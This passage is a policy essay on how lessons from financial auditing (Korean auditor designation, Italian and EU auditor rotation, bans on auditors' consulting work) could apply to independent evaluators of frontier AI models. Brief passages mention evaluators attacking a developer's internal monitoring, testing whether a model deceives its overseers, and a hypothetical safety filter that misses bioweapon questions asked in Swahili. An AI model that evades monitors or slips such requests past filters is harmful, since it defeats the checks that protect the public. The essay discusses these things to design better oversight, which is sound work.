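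A scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering then led the government to extend designation to companies that had done nothing to attract suspicion. Daewoo had committed accounting fraud of 5.7 trillion won, which its auditor, Anjin, had overlooked, according to Asia Economy's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Under a law in force since November 2018, listed companies and some other large ones may choose their auditor for six years in a row, and the Securities and Futures Commission then designates one for the next three. This periodic designation runs alongside the older, selective kind. For the 2026 fiscal year, the regulator sent advance notices to 1,230 companies, 506 under the periodic system and 724 under the selective one, according to Asia Economy's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies*.

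The clearest effect of the Korean reforms has been higher audit fees. Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports the results of a study the Korean Accounting Association did for the financial regulator. Between 2017 and 2021, the average audit took 38% more hours, but fees rose by 84%. Fees charged by auditors under periodic designation rose by 45% in 2020 alone. Companies complained that designated auditors exploited their position, and the association agreed that designation had removed companies' bargaining power. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing auditors' fees.

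The evidence on quality is mixed. The association found smaller discretionary accruals in 2019 and 2020 but could not reach a clear conclusion. As in Gujarat, several reforms were made together, since the government introduced minimum audit hours and stricter audits of internal controls at about the same time. Academic work is more favourable. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found better financial reporting at designated companies, measured by how much they artificially smoothed their earnings. A Korean comparison of companies with and without designated auditors before and after the reform, *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, also found a significant improvement.

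Business groups reply that any gain comes from replacing the auditor and that the state need not pick the new one. A finding by the Accounting Association supports this view. Accruals fell in the year before designation, when the old auditor knew a successor would soon see its work. If the prospect of a successor is enough to reduce accruals, a legal limit on an auditor's tenure might achieve the same result more cheaply, but it would leave the company free to choose a lenient successor.

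Political support for the system has weakened. The Accounting Association suggested extending the period of free choice from six years to nine because it saw no difference in audit quality between the two, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. Since 2025, well-governed companies have been able to defer designation for three years. Asia Economy's *'Periodic Designation System' Grace Period Criteria Revealed* reports that companies need at least 800 out of 1,000 points to qualify, and that they earn points for things such as accounting expertise on the audit committee. KT&G, KB Financial Group and Hyundai Motor Securities won deferrals in September 2025, according to Asia Economy's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral*.

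The regulator will reconsider the whole system from 2027, according to Edaily's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026). It has already begun examining audits that firms took on for very low fees. Companies whose designations ended in 2023 received significant discounts once they could choose their own auditors again, which suggests that price competition quickly returned.

### The American plan for credit ratings

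Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the credit rating agencies that rate those bonds, but after the 2008 financial crisis the United States came close to assigning the agencies instead. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new structured finance product, such as a bond backed by mortgages. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea before writing a rule and allowed it to consider alternatives. In 2012 the SEC's staff recommended a public roundtable, and the SEC never adopted an assignment system.

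Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed business would have less reason to compete on accuracy, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. Critics had made the first argument about Korean auditors before 1984. Back-checks and pay tied to accuracy partly address it, because they reward good work even when the inspected firm can't choose its inspector. AI legislators should note that the plan also failed because Congress left the hardest decision to an agency that could keep postponing it.

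### A clearinghouse or a common fund for AI

Two proposals would take the choice of AI evaluator away from developers. In the first, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee private auditors and assign them to audits. Fees from developers who opt in would fund the system. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let developers choose their evaluators.

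*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a private fund that would select and pay evaluators. Leading developers would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

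Both plans address who chooses the evaluator and who pays it, and the fund could also set fees, which would avoid Korea's dispute over prices. Both are weak because developers can stay out. The clearinghouse's fees are optional, and Koivula and Tlaie expect the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. A developer that expects a bad report could decline to join, which would be another form of opinion shopping. A contributor could also threaten to leave after an unwelcome result. A compulsory levy would solve both problems, but it would need legislation. The same law could give evaluators a right of access, which a private fund cannot grant.

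Any AI version should include back-checks, since there is no evidence from Gujarat that assignment works without them. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of cybersecurity tasks on the same version of a model, with the same tools and settings, and compare scores. The developer would have to preserve that version and give both evaluators equal access. Results would vary somewhat between runs, but a large gap that always favoured the developer would be informative. Back-checking a judgment about whether a model is trying to deceive its overseers is much harder, because two honest evaluators can disagree about the same evidence.

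For the same reason, paying evaluators for accuracy could do harm. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants by the same standard procedures, so disagreement usually meant that the auditor was wrong. In AI testing, an evaluator who is better at eliciting a model's performance may find a dangerous ability that another missed, and paying evaluators to agree would penalise the better one. A clearinghouse could safely penalise invented results and skipped tests, but it should investigate other disagreements before deciding who was right.

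### Who guards the assigner

Assignment moves the power to choose an evaluator, including a lenient one, from the developer to whoever makes the assignments. A government may misuse that power because it wants a domestic company's model to pass quickly, or because it wants to make trouble for a company that has fallen out of favour.

Garcia and Siegel Singh raise a version of this worry in their Federation of American Scientists memo. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, but that agencies can still oversee private auditors. However, the clearinghouse they propose would be federal, so the same pressure could reach the body that accredits and assigns the auditors.

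India's government can issue binding directions to the agency that certifies environmental auditors and to the auditors themselves. If an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's prevails. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, argues that unclear authority and weak transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 has the director of the National Security Agency both set the standards for identifying models with advanced cyber capabilities and decide which models meet them. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they do not depend on developers' money. They do depend on government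 money, so the proposal would protect assessments from developers more than from ministers or presidents.

If software draws the evaluator from a published list by a method that anyone can verify afterwards, an official cannot quietly send a friendly evaluator to a favoured company. Korea's older method of designation gave similar protection without random selection. The regulator ranked audit firms mainly by size and companies by assets, then matched them in order. Bae and colleagues thought companies could hardly ever predict the result.

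A lottery does not control who is on the list, so an official could still influence the outcome by removing a critical evaluator the week before a draw. The body that accredits evaluators should therefore be separate from the one that runs the lottery, publish its reasons for removing anyone, and hold a hearing before any removal while an assignment is pending. Funding also needs protection, because a legislature or a group of developers could weaken the system by withholding money. A levy fixed in law for several years would be safer than annual budgets or voluntary donations.

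None of this would prevent a legislature from gradually weakening the rules. Korean companies complained openly about the cost and have now won deferrals for well-governed firms and a review of the whole system, without needing to influence which auditor they got. Some of their complaints were justified, but an AI clearinghouse should expect similar lobbying from much richer companies. Publishing back-check results from the start would give it some evidence to defend itself with.

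### Matching evaluators to specialised risks

Gujarat could use a simple lottery because any certified private auditor could measure emissions at any plant in the experiment. AI evaluators are not interchangeable, as the different specialists who tested OpenAI's o3 show. A lottery could assign an expert on deception to test whether a model can help someone build biological weapons, and that evaluation would be of little use even though the evaluator was independent.

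Korea partly solves this problem by sorting audit firms into four tiers, based on factors such as the number of accountants and the ability to pay damages. Only top-tier firms have been able to audit listed companies with assets of 2 to 5 trillion won. A July 2026 proposal, described by 성 (2026) in *우수 회계법인에 상위 상장사 감사 허용⋯규정변경 예고*, would let second-tier firms audit these companies too if they scored well enough on audit quality. The change would put less weight on size, which is a poor measure of competence and would be a worse one in AI, where a team of ten may know more about a particular risk than a large consultancy.

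A clearinghouse could instead run a separate draw for each type of risk, among evaluators who have shown that they can test for it. Each draw would have fewer entrants, and only one or two might remain after the clearinghouse removed those with conflicts of interest. The developer could then predict the result.

Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit complex work such as financial auditing, where an auditor must first learn the client's books. Longer assignments may suit AI evaluation for the same reason, particularly when evaluators examine a company's internal safeguards. A nonrenewable assignment could, for example, cover all of a developer's major releases for two years.

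A mixed system would probably work best. The lottery would select a lead evaluator from the larger group of organisations able to plan an assessment and judge its results. The lead evaluator would then hire specialists in biology, cybersecurity or other risks and pay them from the common fund. The developer might still guess which specialists would be hired, but it could not choose them, set their fees or decide whether they were rehired.

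## Compulsory rotation of auditors: Italy and the European Union

A legal limit on an auditor's tenure gives the auditor less to gain from pleasing the client. Such limits take two forms. Under firm rotation, the company must hire a different audit firm after a set number of years. Under partner rotation, the firm may keep the client but must replace the partner who leads the audit.

### Two predictions about long service

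*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against rotation. Supporters expect long service to breed familiarity, stale audit routines and a wish to protect future fees. They think a new auditor will notice things the old one had stopped seeing, and that the old one will work harder in its last year because a competitor is about to read its files. The American audit regulator once quoted a remark that Arthur Andersen would have had a very different relationship with Enron if it had known in 1996 that a rival would take over in 1997. Enron was an energy company whose accounting scandal brought down Andersen, its auditor.

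Opponents of compulsory rotation expect a new auditor to miss errors because it does not yet know the business. They also think an auditor with a fixed end date has less reason to learn things about a client that it can't use elsewhere. Rotating partners within the same firm loses less knowledge, since the team and its files stay, but a new partner is less free than a rival firm to say that the previous partner made a mistake.

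### How the studies measure audit quality

Researchers cannot observe whether an auditor gave in to a client, so they look for traces in the published accounts. One common trace is abnormal accruals. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, use a version based on working capital, which is mostly stock and unpaid customer bills minus what the company owes its suppliers. They assume that working capital (WC) should grow in step with sales (S), and treat the rest as abnormal:

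$$\text{abnormal accruals}_t = WC_t - \frac{WC_{t-1}}{S_{t-1}} \times S_t$$

Suppose a company had sales of €100 million last year and working capital of €20 million. If sales rise to €110 million, working capital should rise to €22 million. If it rises to €25 million instead, the abnormal part is €3 million, or 2.7% of sales. Managers may have booked sales too early or overvalued the stock, and the auditor may have let them. But the company may simply have given its customers longer to pay. A low figure is ambiguous too. Cameran and her co-authors treat cautious accounts as a sign of good auditing, although too much caution also misstates profit.

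Restatements, in which a company corrects its earlier accounts, are a more direct measure of errors, but they include only the errors that somebody found. A new auditor may uncover its predecessor's mistakes, so restatements could rise as auditing improves. Penalties against auditors also depend on which audits the regulator examines.

### Italy's nine-year limit

Italy adopted compulsory rotation of audit firms in 1975, and the rule took effect for all listed companies in the mid-1980s. At first, companies appointed an auditor for three years, could renew the appointment twice and then had to hire another firm. Most kept the same auditor for the full nine years. A 2006 reform replaced the three short terms with a single nine-year term.

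Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied the old system, using 1,184 annual accounts from 171 non-financial listed companies between 1985 and 2004, all audited by large firms. They expected auditors to be stricter in the third term, when they could no longer be reappointed. Abnormal accruals were lower in the third term than in the first, by an average of 1.2% of sales. Companies also recognised losses sooner, and investors appeared to trust reported profits more.

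However, the opposing theory predicts the same result, because an auditor in its eighth year knows the client well and also has no reappointment to protect. The timing slightly favours the reappointment explanation. An auditor probably learns most in its first two terms, but in a simple comparison of averages, accruals hardly differed between those terms and then fell in the third.

Other Italian evidence suggests that inexperience with a company makes audits worse. Cameran and colleagues report that 58% of the stock market regulator's disciplinary measures against audit partners between 1992 and 2004 concerned the first three years of an engagement. Those years made up only 39% of their own sample, so their share of the disciplinary measures probably doesn't just reflect how common they were. An earlier study at Bocconi University in Milan, described in Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears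 over auditor rotation*, found that the regulator was most likely to caution auditors in their first year with a company.

The best evidence on costs comes from *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015), which examined fees and working hours at large audit firms using 667 observations from 2006 to 2009. Outgoing auditors did not reduce their effort, but they charged 7% more than normal in their final year. New auditors charged 16% less than normal while working 17% more hours, so they earned roughly 28% less per hour. They later raised their fees above the normal level by more than the initial discount. Despite the extra hours, the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than later. The team concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation.

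By then auditors served a single nine-year term, so a new auditor did not have to worry about renewal. Inexperience is therefore the more likely reason for the weak audits in the early years, although some of these engagements had begun under the old rule. Neither study compared Italian companies with similar ones that had no limit, so the studies show how audits change over nine years but not whether a nine-year limit is better than none.

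### Changing the firm or changing the partner

In 2006 Italy also began to require a new lead partner after six years, which let researchers compare partner rotation with firm rotation in one country. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) covers the years 2006 to 2012. After a change of partner, its measures of earnings manipulation fell by 26% to 36%. A change of firm brought no further improvement, and investors seemed to regard it as a net cost.

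Horton and colleagues are careful not to treat this as an argument for rotating only partners. Partners in Italy knew that a rival firm would eventually take over their files, and fear of embarrassment may have made them more careful. Partner rotation might work less well without that prospect. Gipper, Hail and Leuz found no improvement from partner rotation in the United States, which does not have firm rotation, and their result fits this explanation. Nobody can test it in Italy, because Italy has never had partner rotation alone.

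SNAU's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon*, a Ukrainian university's summary of research on Italy, explains that limits on firm and partner tenure can together leave a partner with little time with a client. If the first partner serves six of the firm's nine years, the second gets only three and so has less reason to learn the client's business.

### The European ten-year rule

After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Commission argued that partner rotation was not enough, partly because a new partner was unlikely to criticise a colleague's work. It also hoped that firm rotation would open the market to smaller audit firms. This led to EU Regulation 537/2014, which has applied since June 2016 to "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

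The regulation limits an audit firm to ten years with one client, followed by a four-year break. The Commission had proposed six years. Key audit partners must leave the client's audit after seven years and stay off it for three. Member states may set a shorter limit for firms, and Italy kept its nine-year limit. Member states may also extend the ten years to 20 if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it appoints a second firm and the two sign a joint report. In exceptional cases, a regulator can grant another two years after that. The existing auditor can win the tender, so in some countries the ten-year limit in effect only requires companies to hold one.

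Two provisions reduce the loss of knowledge. Audit firms must replace senior staff gradually instead of changing the whole team at once, and an outgoing firm must give its successor access to certain earlier reports and to information it sent to regulators.

Studies since the reform are more favourable to firm rotation. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined key audit matters, the passages in which auditors describe the most significant issues in an audit. Federsel found signs of a fresh look after a change of firm, but thought individual partners might have limited influence, perhaps because the rest of the team changes only gradually. This is nearly the reverse of the Italian result, possibly because the two studies measure different things. A new firm may write about different problems without being any more willing to make the client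 change its figures.

The European Capital Markets Institute's *Study on the Audit Directive* concluded that the reform increased independence but did little for competition. The four largest firms kept a very high market share, and smaller firms were less likely to bid for complex clients. Members of audit committees said that rotation had improved quality, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent, though both groups have a stake in the answer. Italian fees still seem to fall when auditors change. *Auditor Changes and Audit Fees in Italy* (McKeon, 2019) reports that 11 of 100 large and mid-sized listed companies changed auditor between 2016 and 2017, and seven of them paid less afterwards.

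Research worldwide is almost evenly divided on auditor rotation. Florio reviewed 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022 and classed 43 as favourable to rotation, 41 as unfavourable, 33 as neutral and 11 as mixed. Studies of firm rotation tended to be more favourable in countries that had adopted it. Many of the unfavourable studies are American and compare long auditor-client relationships with short ones, where either side could leave at any time. These comparisons provide little evidence about forced changes, because bad matches may end early and leave mostly good ones among the long relationships.

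### Spain's repeal and the American refusal

Spain introduced a nine-year limit in 1988 and repealed it in 1995, before any company had to change auditors, so the repeal is weak evidence against rotation. A later study by Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues compared audits before and after the repeal and found no significant difference in quality. The European reform brought the limit back in 2016. South Korea and Indonesia also tried firm rotation and dropped it. Florio thinks the research supports their decisions to drop it, though her review lists a study favourable to rotation from each country.

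The United States has required audit partners to rotate since 1978, at first every seven years and, since the post-Enron reforms, every five. In 2003 Congress's audit office considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms as well. It concluded that this might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, given the cost of changing auditors and the knowledge lost, and preferred to wait for the other reforms to take effect. The audit regulator considered firm rotation again in 2011 and received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the regulator from requiring firm rotation, and the regulator dropped the idea after what Tysiac, in *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*, calls pushback from legislators.

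The concern about cost was reasonable. In *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule*, Zanella relays a warning from the Italian fee study that the harm could be greater in a market as large as the American one. But the evidence for partner rotation, which the United States kept, is not clearly stronger, and Florio finds its benefits there "far from compelling".

### What a new AI evaluator would have to learn

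New auditors in Italy could work extra hours, but an AI evaluator often can't, because the developer decides how much time it gets before a release. A successor to the METR employee who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring would have to learn the company's infrastructure from scratch, and some of that knowledge might be out of date by the time they acquired it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

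Rotation creates much more start-up work for some kinds of evaluation than for others. An evaluator that runs its own cybersecurity tasks on each new model can take most of its methods from one developer to the next. One that examines internal safeguards has to learn, at each new developer, who can override an alarm, which logs are reliable and how the staff really use the system.

A European-style duty to hand over past reports to the next evaluator would help. In AI it should also cover test environments, transcripts and a list of unresolved disputes with the developer. Evaluators' confidentiality agreements could block the handover, so a rotation rule would have to override them. However, a successor that starts from the old evaluator's files may inherit its blind spots. The successor could be asked to write its own test plan before reading the files.

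Every change of evaluator also increases the number of organisations that know the developer's secrets. If the evaluator changed every two years, five organisations would learn them within a decade. A leak of model weights or of an unpatched weakness in a safeguard could do more damage than a leak of financial accounts. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. That reduces the risk, but developers could still cite security as a reason to give each new evaluator less access than the last.

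### Years or model generations

A ten-year limit would be nearly useless in a field where models change within months. The limit could instead count model generations, so that an evaluator leaves after testing, say, three. That would also put the handover between releases, so the new evaluator would start with a new model.

A developer could manipulate a limit counted in model generations, because it decides what counts as a generation. If the law allowed Fernhill to test three generations of Orrin's models, Orrin could remove a critical evaluator within a year by giving three small updates new names. It could keep a lenient one by releasing major advances as updates. A regulator could define a generation as a model trained from scratch, but further training can greatly change what an existing model can do. Counting generations also misses part of the problem, because familiarity grows with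 the time people spend together, however many models they test.

A limit in years is harder to manipulate. It should allow a short extension so that an evaluator can finish assessing a release already under way. No study has established the right limit for AI evaluators. Two years may be enough for routine capability tests, and perhaps four for work on internal safeguards, where learning takes longer. There may also be too few evaluators for even this slow rotation.

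### A new organisation, a new lead or a fresh reviewer

Replacing the lead assessor is the cheapest form of rotation and keeps the organisation's knowledge. It suits evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff. But the developer still controls the organisation's income and access, and the Commission's concern about rotating only audit partners applies even more to AI. In an evaluator with 25 staff, the new lead probably works closely with the old one and may have helped with last year's report.

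For each major release, a fresh reviewer from another organisation could provide the missing criticism by reading the evidence, questioning the main judgments and rerunning a few tests, while the regular evaluator stayed in place. If auditors are careful because they fear embarrassment, this would create that fear every few months instead of once a decade, without losing what the regular evaluator has learned. The reviewer would need real access to the evidence and the right to record a disagreement. Neither the evaluator nor the developer should choose the reviewer, since both would prefer a lenient one.

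The most sensible arrangement is probably to change the lead evaluator every year or two, use a fresh reviewer for major releases, and let the evaluating organisation serve longer before it must be replaced. The evidence for this is indirect. Horton and colleagues' results support changing the person in charge, but this may apply only when an outsider will eventually see the work.

Under Italy's present rule, the nine-year term is a minimum as well as a maximum, so a company can no longer replace its auditor every three years. A guaranteed term is worth copying for AI evaluators, and is more urgent than a maximum one, because developers can currently stop using an evaluator whenever they like. The guarantee would have to include access to the models, or a developer could keep an unwelcome evaluator under contract and give it nothing to test.

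## Keeping paid advice apart from testing

A guaranteed term protects what an evaluator earns from testing, but a developer can still reward or punish the evaluator through other contracts. Suppose Orrin pays Fernhill $200,000 a year for tests and $2 million for help with safeguards. Fernhill has a strong reason to soften a report that could lead Orrin to end the larger contract. Fernhill may also have to test safeguards it designed, a conflict known in the accounting code as a self-review threat.

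Self-review and financial influence need different remedies because either can arise without the other. An evaluator that advises a developer for free can still end up judging its own work, and one that is paid for work unrelated to the test can still soften its report.

### From disclosure to full separation

Disclosure is the weakest remedy. In 2000 the SEC began requiring American companies to publish what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services, according to Lim and Tan's *Non-audit service fees and audit quality* (2008). Readers can then give a report less weight, but the auditor still has the same reason to please the client.

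A fee cap limits how much advisory income an auditor can lose. European Union law applies a cap after an auditor has sold permitted advice to a public-interest entity for three years in a row. The auditor may then charge that entity no more for advice than 70% of the average audit fee over the last three years. A bank that paid €900,000, €1 million and €1.1 million for its audits could buy at most €700,000 of advice from its auditor. This formula would work badly in AI testing. METR charges nothing for its evaluations, so its cap would be zero, while a commercial evaluator could raise its cap by charging more for tests.

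Other rules ban particular services, whatever they cost. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron, which had paid Arthur Andersen about as much for advice as for the audit. The act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), forbids auditors to sell an audit client eight kinds of service:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- valuations
- actuarial work
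- outsourced internal auditing
- management or human resources functions
- broking, investment advice or investment banking
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

The audit regulator can add to the list or grant exemptions. Most other services, including tax advice, need advance approval from the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit.

The European list also covers the design of internal controls over financial information and most tax work, though member states may allow some of the tax work. Designing such controls is similar to designing an AI developer's safeguards, and the EU treats it as especially serious. If another firm in the auditor's network designs these controls for a client's subsidiary outside the EU, the law presumes that the auditor's independence is affected and that no measure can remedy this.

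ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, has a simpler rule. A certifier may not design or make the products it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients. This is a better model for AI than the accounting lists, because AI evaluators also judge a technical product.

Besides banning certain services, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has separated auditing from consulting inside the four largest audit firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Under the principles in the FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024), each audit practice has its own profit and loss account and a board made up mostly of outsiders. The practice must earn at least 75% of its revenue from audits and deal with the rest of the firm at market prices. Auditors may not earn rewards for passing sales to their consulting colleagues. The FRC's *Big Four audit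 firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) reports significant improvements in the firms' governance. But auditors and consultants remain partners in one business, and nobody has yet shown that the change improved audits.

The strongest remedy is to split the firm. The European Commission proposed in 2011 that large firms with many public-interest clients should sell only audits, but the final law was milder. EY later planned its own split, Project Everest, which Irish Examiner's *EY calls off plan to split audit, consulting units* describes as a response to regulators' concerns about conflicts of interest. EY's American executive committee stopped the plan in April 2023, after the firm had spent more than $100 million on it, according to CFO Dive.

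EY's American audit leaders objected to losing most of their tax partners to the consulting business, arguing that this would damage audits and weaken the audit business financially, according to The Irish Times' *EY US to embark on €456m cost savings after scuppering break-up plan* (2023). They had a commercial interest in keeping those partners, but auditors do need tax experts. The British rules let such specialists work elsewhere in the firm as long as the audit practice pays a market price for their work.

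### Whether advice makes audits worse

Three American studies from the early 2000s reached different conclusions about advisory fees. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies paying higher advisory fees had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to report small earnings surprises, which can be a sign that managers adjusted profits to reach analysts' forecasts. Higher audit fees were associated with smaller accruals and fewer small surprises. The drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act relied on this study, according to Habib's *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* (2012).

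By contrast, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between advisory fees and auditors' willingness to issue going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. They attributed this to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than to gain from pleasing a client.

*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used data from 1995 to 2000 to compare the fees paid to auditors by companies that restated their accounts and by similar companies that did not. Restatements were not significantly linked to fees for designing financial systems or for internal auditing, both of which Congress had since banned auditors from providing to companies they audit. They were somewhat more common at companies that paid more for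 unspecified services, which made up only 4.6% of all fees in the sample. Companies that paid more for tax advice, which Congress still allowed, had fewer restatements.

The studies' results differ partly because they measure different failures. Accruals can reveal small exaggerations that an auditor tolerated. Going-concern opinions are the auditor's own decision, but they matter only for companies in trouble, and good advice may have rescued some of those. Restatements reveal more serious errors, but they are rare. All three findings could be correct if advisory fees make auditors more tolerant of small exaggerations but not of large errors or likely bankruptcies.

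The choice of fee measure matters too. Frankel and colleagues measured advisory fees as a share of everything the client paid its auditor, but a small client can have a high share and still bring in little of a large audit firm's revenue. Habib notes that at least three later papers challenged their result.

Later reviews suggest that any average effect is small. Habib combined earlier studies and found that higher advisory fees went with worse financial reporting, but the correlation was only 0.02, which means fees would account for about 0.04% of the variation in reporting quality. Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*, reviewed 124 studies and found that most showed no significant effect on actual quality, although most studies of investors' perceptions did find harm. Quick and colleagues conclude that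 bans are a suitable way to protect confidence in audits, but that the evidence does not justify them as a way to improve audits.

Most British studies in the review, however, found that advice was associated with worse audits, and Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors with higher advisory fees gave fewer going-concern warnings. Publication bias could distort the overall results in either direction. Quick and colleagues point out that journals publish fewer studies that find no effect, which would make advice look more harmful than it is. But the accounting researcher Jere Francis, quoted by Habib, thought that the profession disliked the Frankel study and that some academics were sympathetic to papers refuting it.

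Most of these studies also mix two opposite effects, because advice can teach auditors about a client while making them more dependent on that client. Studying advice that a client buys later avoids this problem, since auditors can't have learned from work they haven't done yet. Causholli and colleagues, cited in the review by Quick and colleagues, found that future advisory fees were associated with more earnings management in the United States before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but not afterwards. The act may have helped, although Andersen's collapse probably also made auditors more careful.

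Selling advice can lower audit quality even for clients who buy little of it. *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* (Roddel, 2020) describes research on American audit offices from 2005 to 2015, based on 29,502 observations. Restatements were more common among clients of offices that focused heavily on advice, even when the client bought little. Audit quality began to decline when advice made up about a quarter of an office's fees from audit clients. The researchers think consulting distracts auditors from their main job, a problem that a ban on advising one's own audit clients would only partly address.

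Kinney and colleagues found that auditors who designed their clients' financial systems did no harm, as measured by restatements. Supporters of a ban on paid advice by AI evaluators have most trouble explaining this finding, because designing financial systems is the accounting work closest to designing an AI safeguard. However, restatements are a poor test of self-review. An auditor that cannot see the flaws in a system it designed will find fewer errors, so its clients may issue fewer restatements.

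DeFond and colleagues' explanation is another reason not to assume that paid advice would be as harmless in AI. Auditors of listed companies know that investors may sue them if a client fails. AI evaluators' legal duties to the public are much less settled, so they probably have less reason to resist a valuable client. The evidence from accounting is too weak to show that a ban on combining paid advice with testing would make AI tests more accurate, but it would remove an obvious reason to distrust them.

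### What AI evaluators sell

Some organisations that test AI models do other business with developers. Scale AI has sold them training data while publishing rankings of their models. Gray Swan has offered both red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and filters meant to block such attacks. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, is also a consultancy.

Rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest are still mostly voluntary. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord calls for independent assessments but doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai thinks assessors should disclose commercial relationships before they start and document how they manage conflicts. Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. Schellman sells AI assurance and could profit from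 stricter standards, but Desai's criticism of the accord is fair.

Disclosure alone is too weak for services that shape what the evaluator later tests. The following rules would apply to any developer whose models the evaluator assesses:

| Service | Problem in a later test | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | The work is already a form of testing, but a private contract may keep bad results secret | Allow it with disclosure, on terms that let the evaluator use the findings in its public assessment |
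| Safeguard design | The evaluator judges its own design | Ban |
| Training data | The evaluator judges a model it helped to train, and its data may resemble its own test questions | Ban |
| Monitoring tools | Reporting a missed incident would damage the evaluator's own product | Ban |

The bans should cover the whole organisation and its affiliates, or Fernhill could move its safeguard business into a sister company and keep the profits. They should also apply for a period before and after the test, as the EU's rules for auditing large online platforms already do, so that Orrin could not promise Fernhill a design contract that would start as soon as the report was out.

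A British-style separation would suit a large consultancy but not Fernhill, which is too small to run two businesses with separate boards. A large consultancy should still obey the bans, because separate accounts do not stop the parent firm from caring about its biggest client.

If the bans covered only Fernhill's testing clients, Fernhill could still sell safeguards to one of Orrin's competitors. It would then profit if Orrin's safeguards looked worse. Evaluators whose reports the public relies on should therefore avoid selling safeguards to any frontier developer, or at least disclose every such contract in each report.

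### Reporting a flaw without designing the fix

Developers and evaluators can object that the best way to understand a defence is to help build it, and a strict ban could leave testing to people who know less. Accounting research offers some support for this. Lim and Tan studied 1,692 annual observations of financially distressed companies from 2000 and 2001. Higher advisory fees were associated with more going-concern warnings when the auditor specialised in the client's industry, but not otherwise. Specialists may learn more from advisory work, or they may care more about their reputation. Their advantage did not appear in discretionary accruals, so the evidence is mixed even for them.

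In AI, evaluators can get much of this knowledge without selling advice. The METR employee who tested Anthropic's monitoring systems learned about them by attacking them. Evaluators need access to code, logs and staff to do this, and developers can grant it without hiring them to design anything. A ban would still exclude some people with rare design experience, but they could work for the developer or test safeguards they had no part in building.

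Evaluators should still be free to explain what they find. Suppose Fernhill discovers that Orrin's filter blocks questions about biological weapons in English but misses many of them in Swahili. Fernhill should report the prompts it used, how often they got past the filter and how dangerous the answers were. It can also say what a repair would have to achieve, such as blocking the same requests equally well in every language the model supports. But it should not write the new filter, supply examples to train it or choose between competing designs.

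A simple test of this line is whether later criticism of the repair would also be criticism of Fernhill. If the repair fails, Fernhill can report the failure without embarrassment only if Orrin chose the design. METR's urgent recommendation on gpt-oss was on the right side of this line, because METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the "High" level but did not write them. If METR had written the criteria, it might later have had to judge whether its own threshold was too lenient.

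Some advice will be hard to classify. A helpful engineer who recommends testing a filter in more languages could easily go on, in the same conversation, to suggest retraining it on translated prompts, which is a design choice. Evaluators should therefore put recommendations in writing and publish them where security allows, so that outsiders can see who proposed what.

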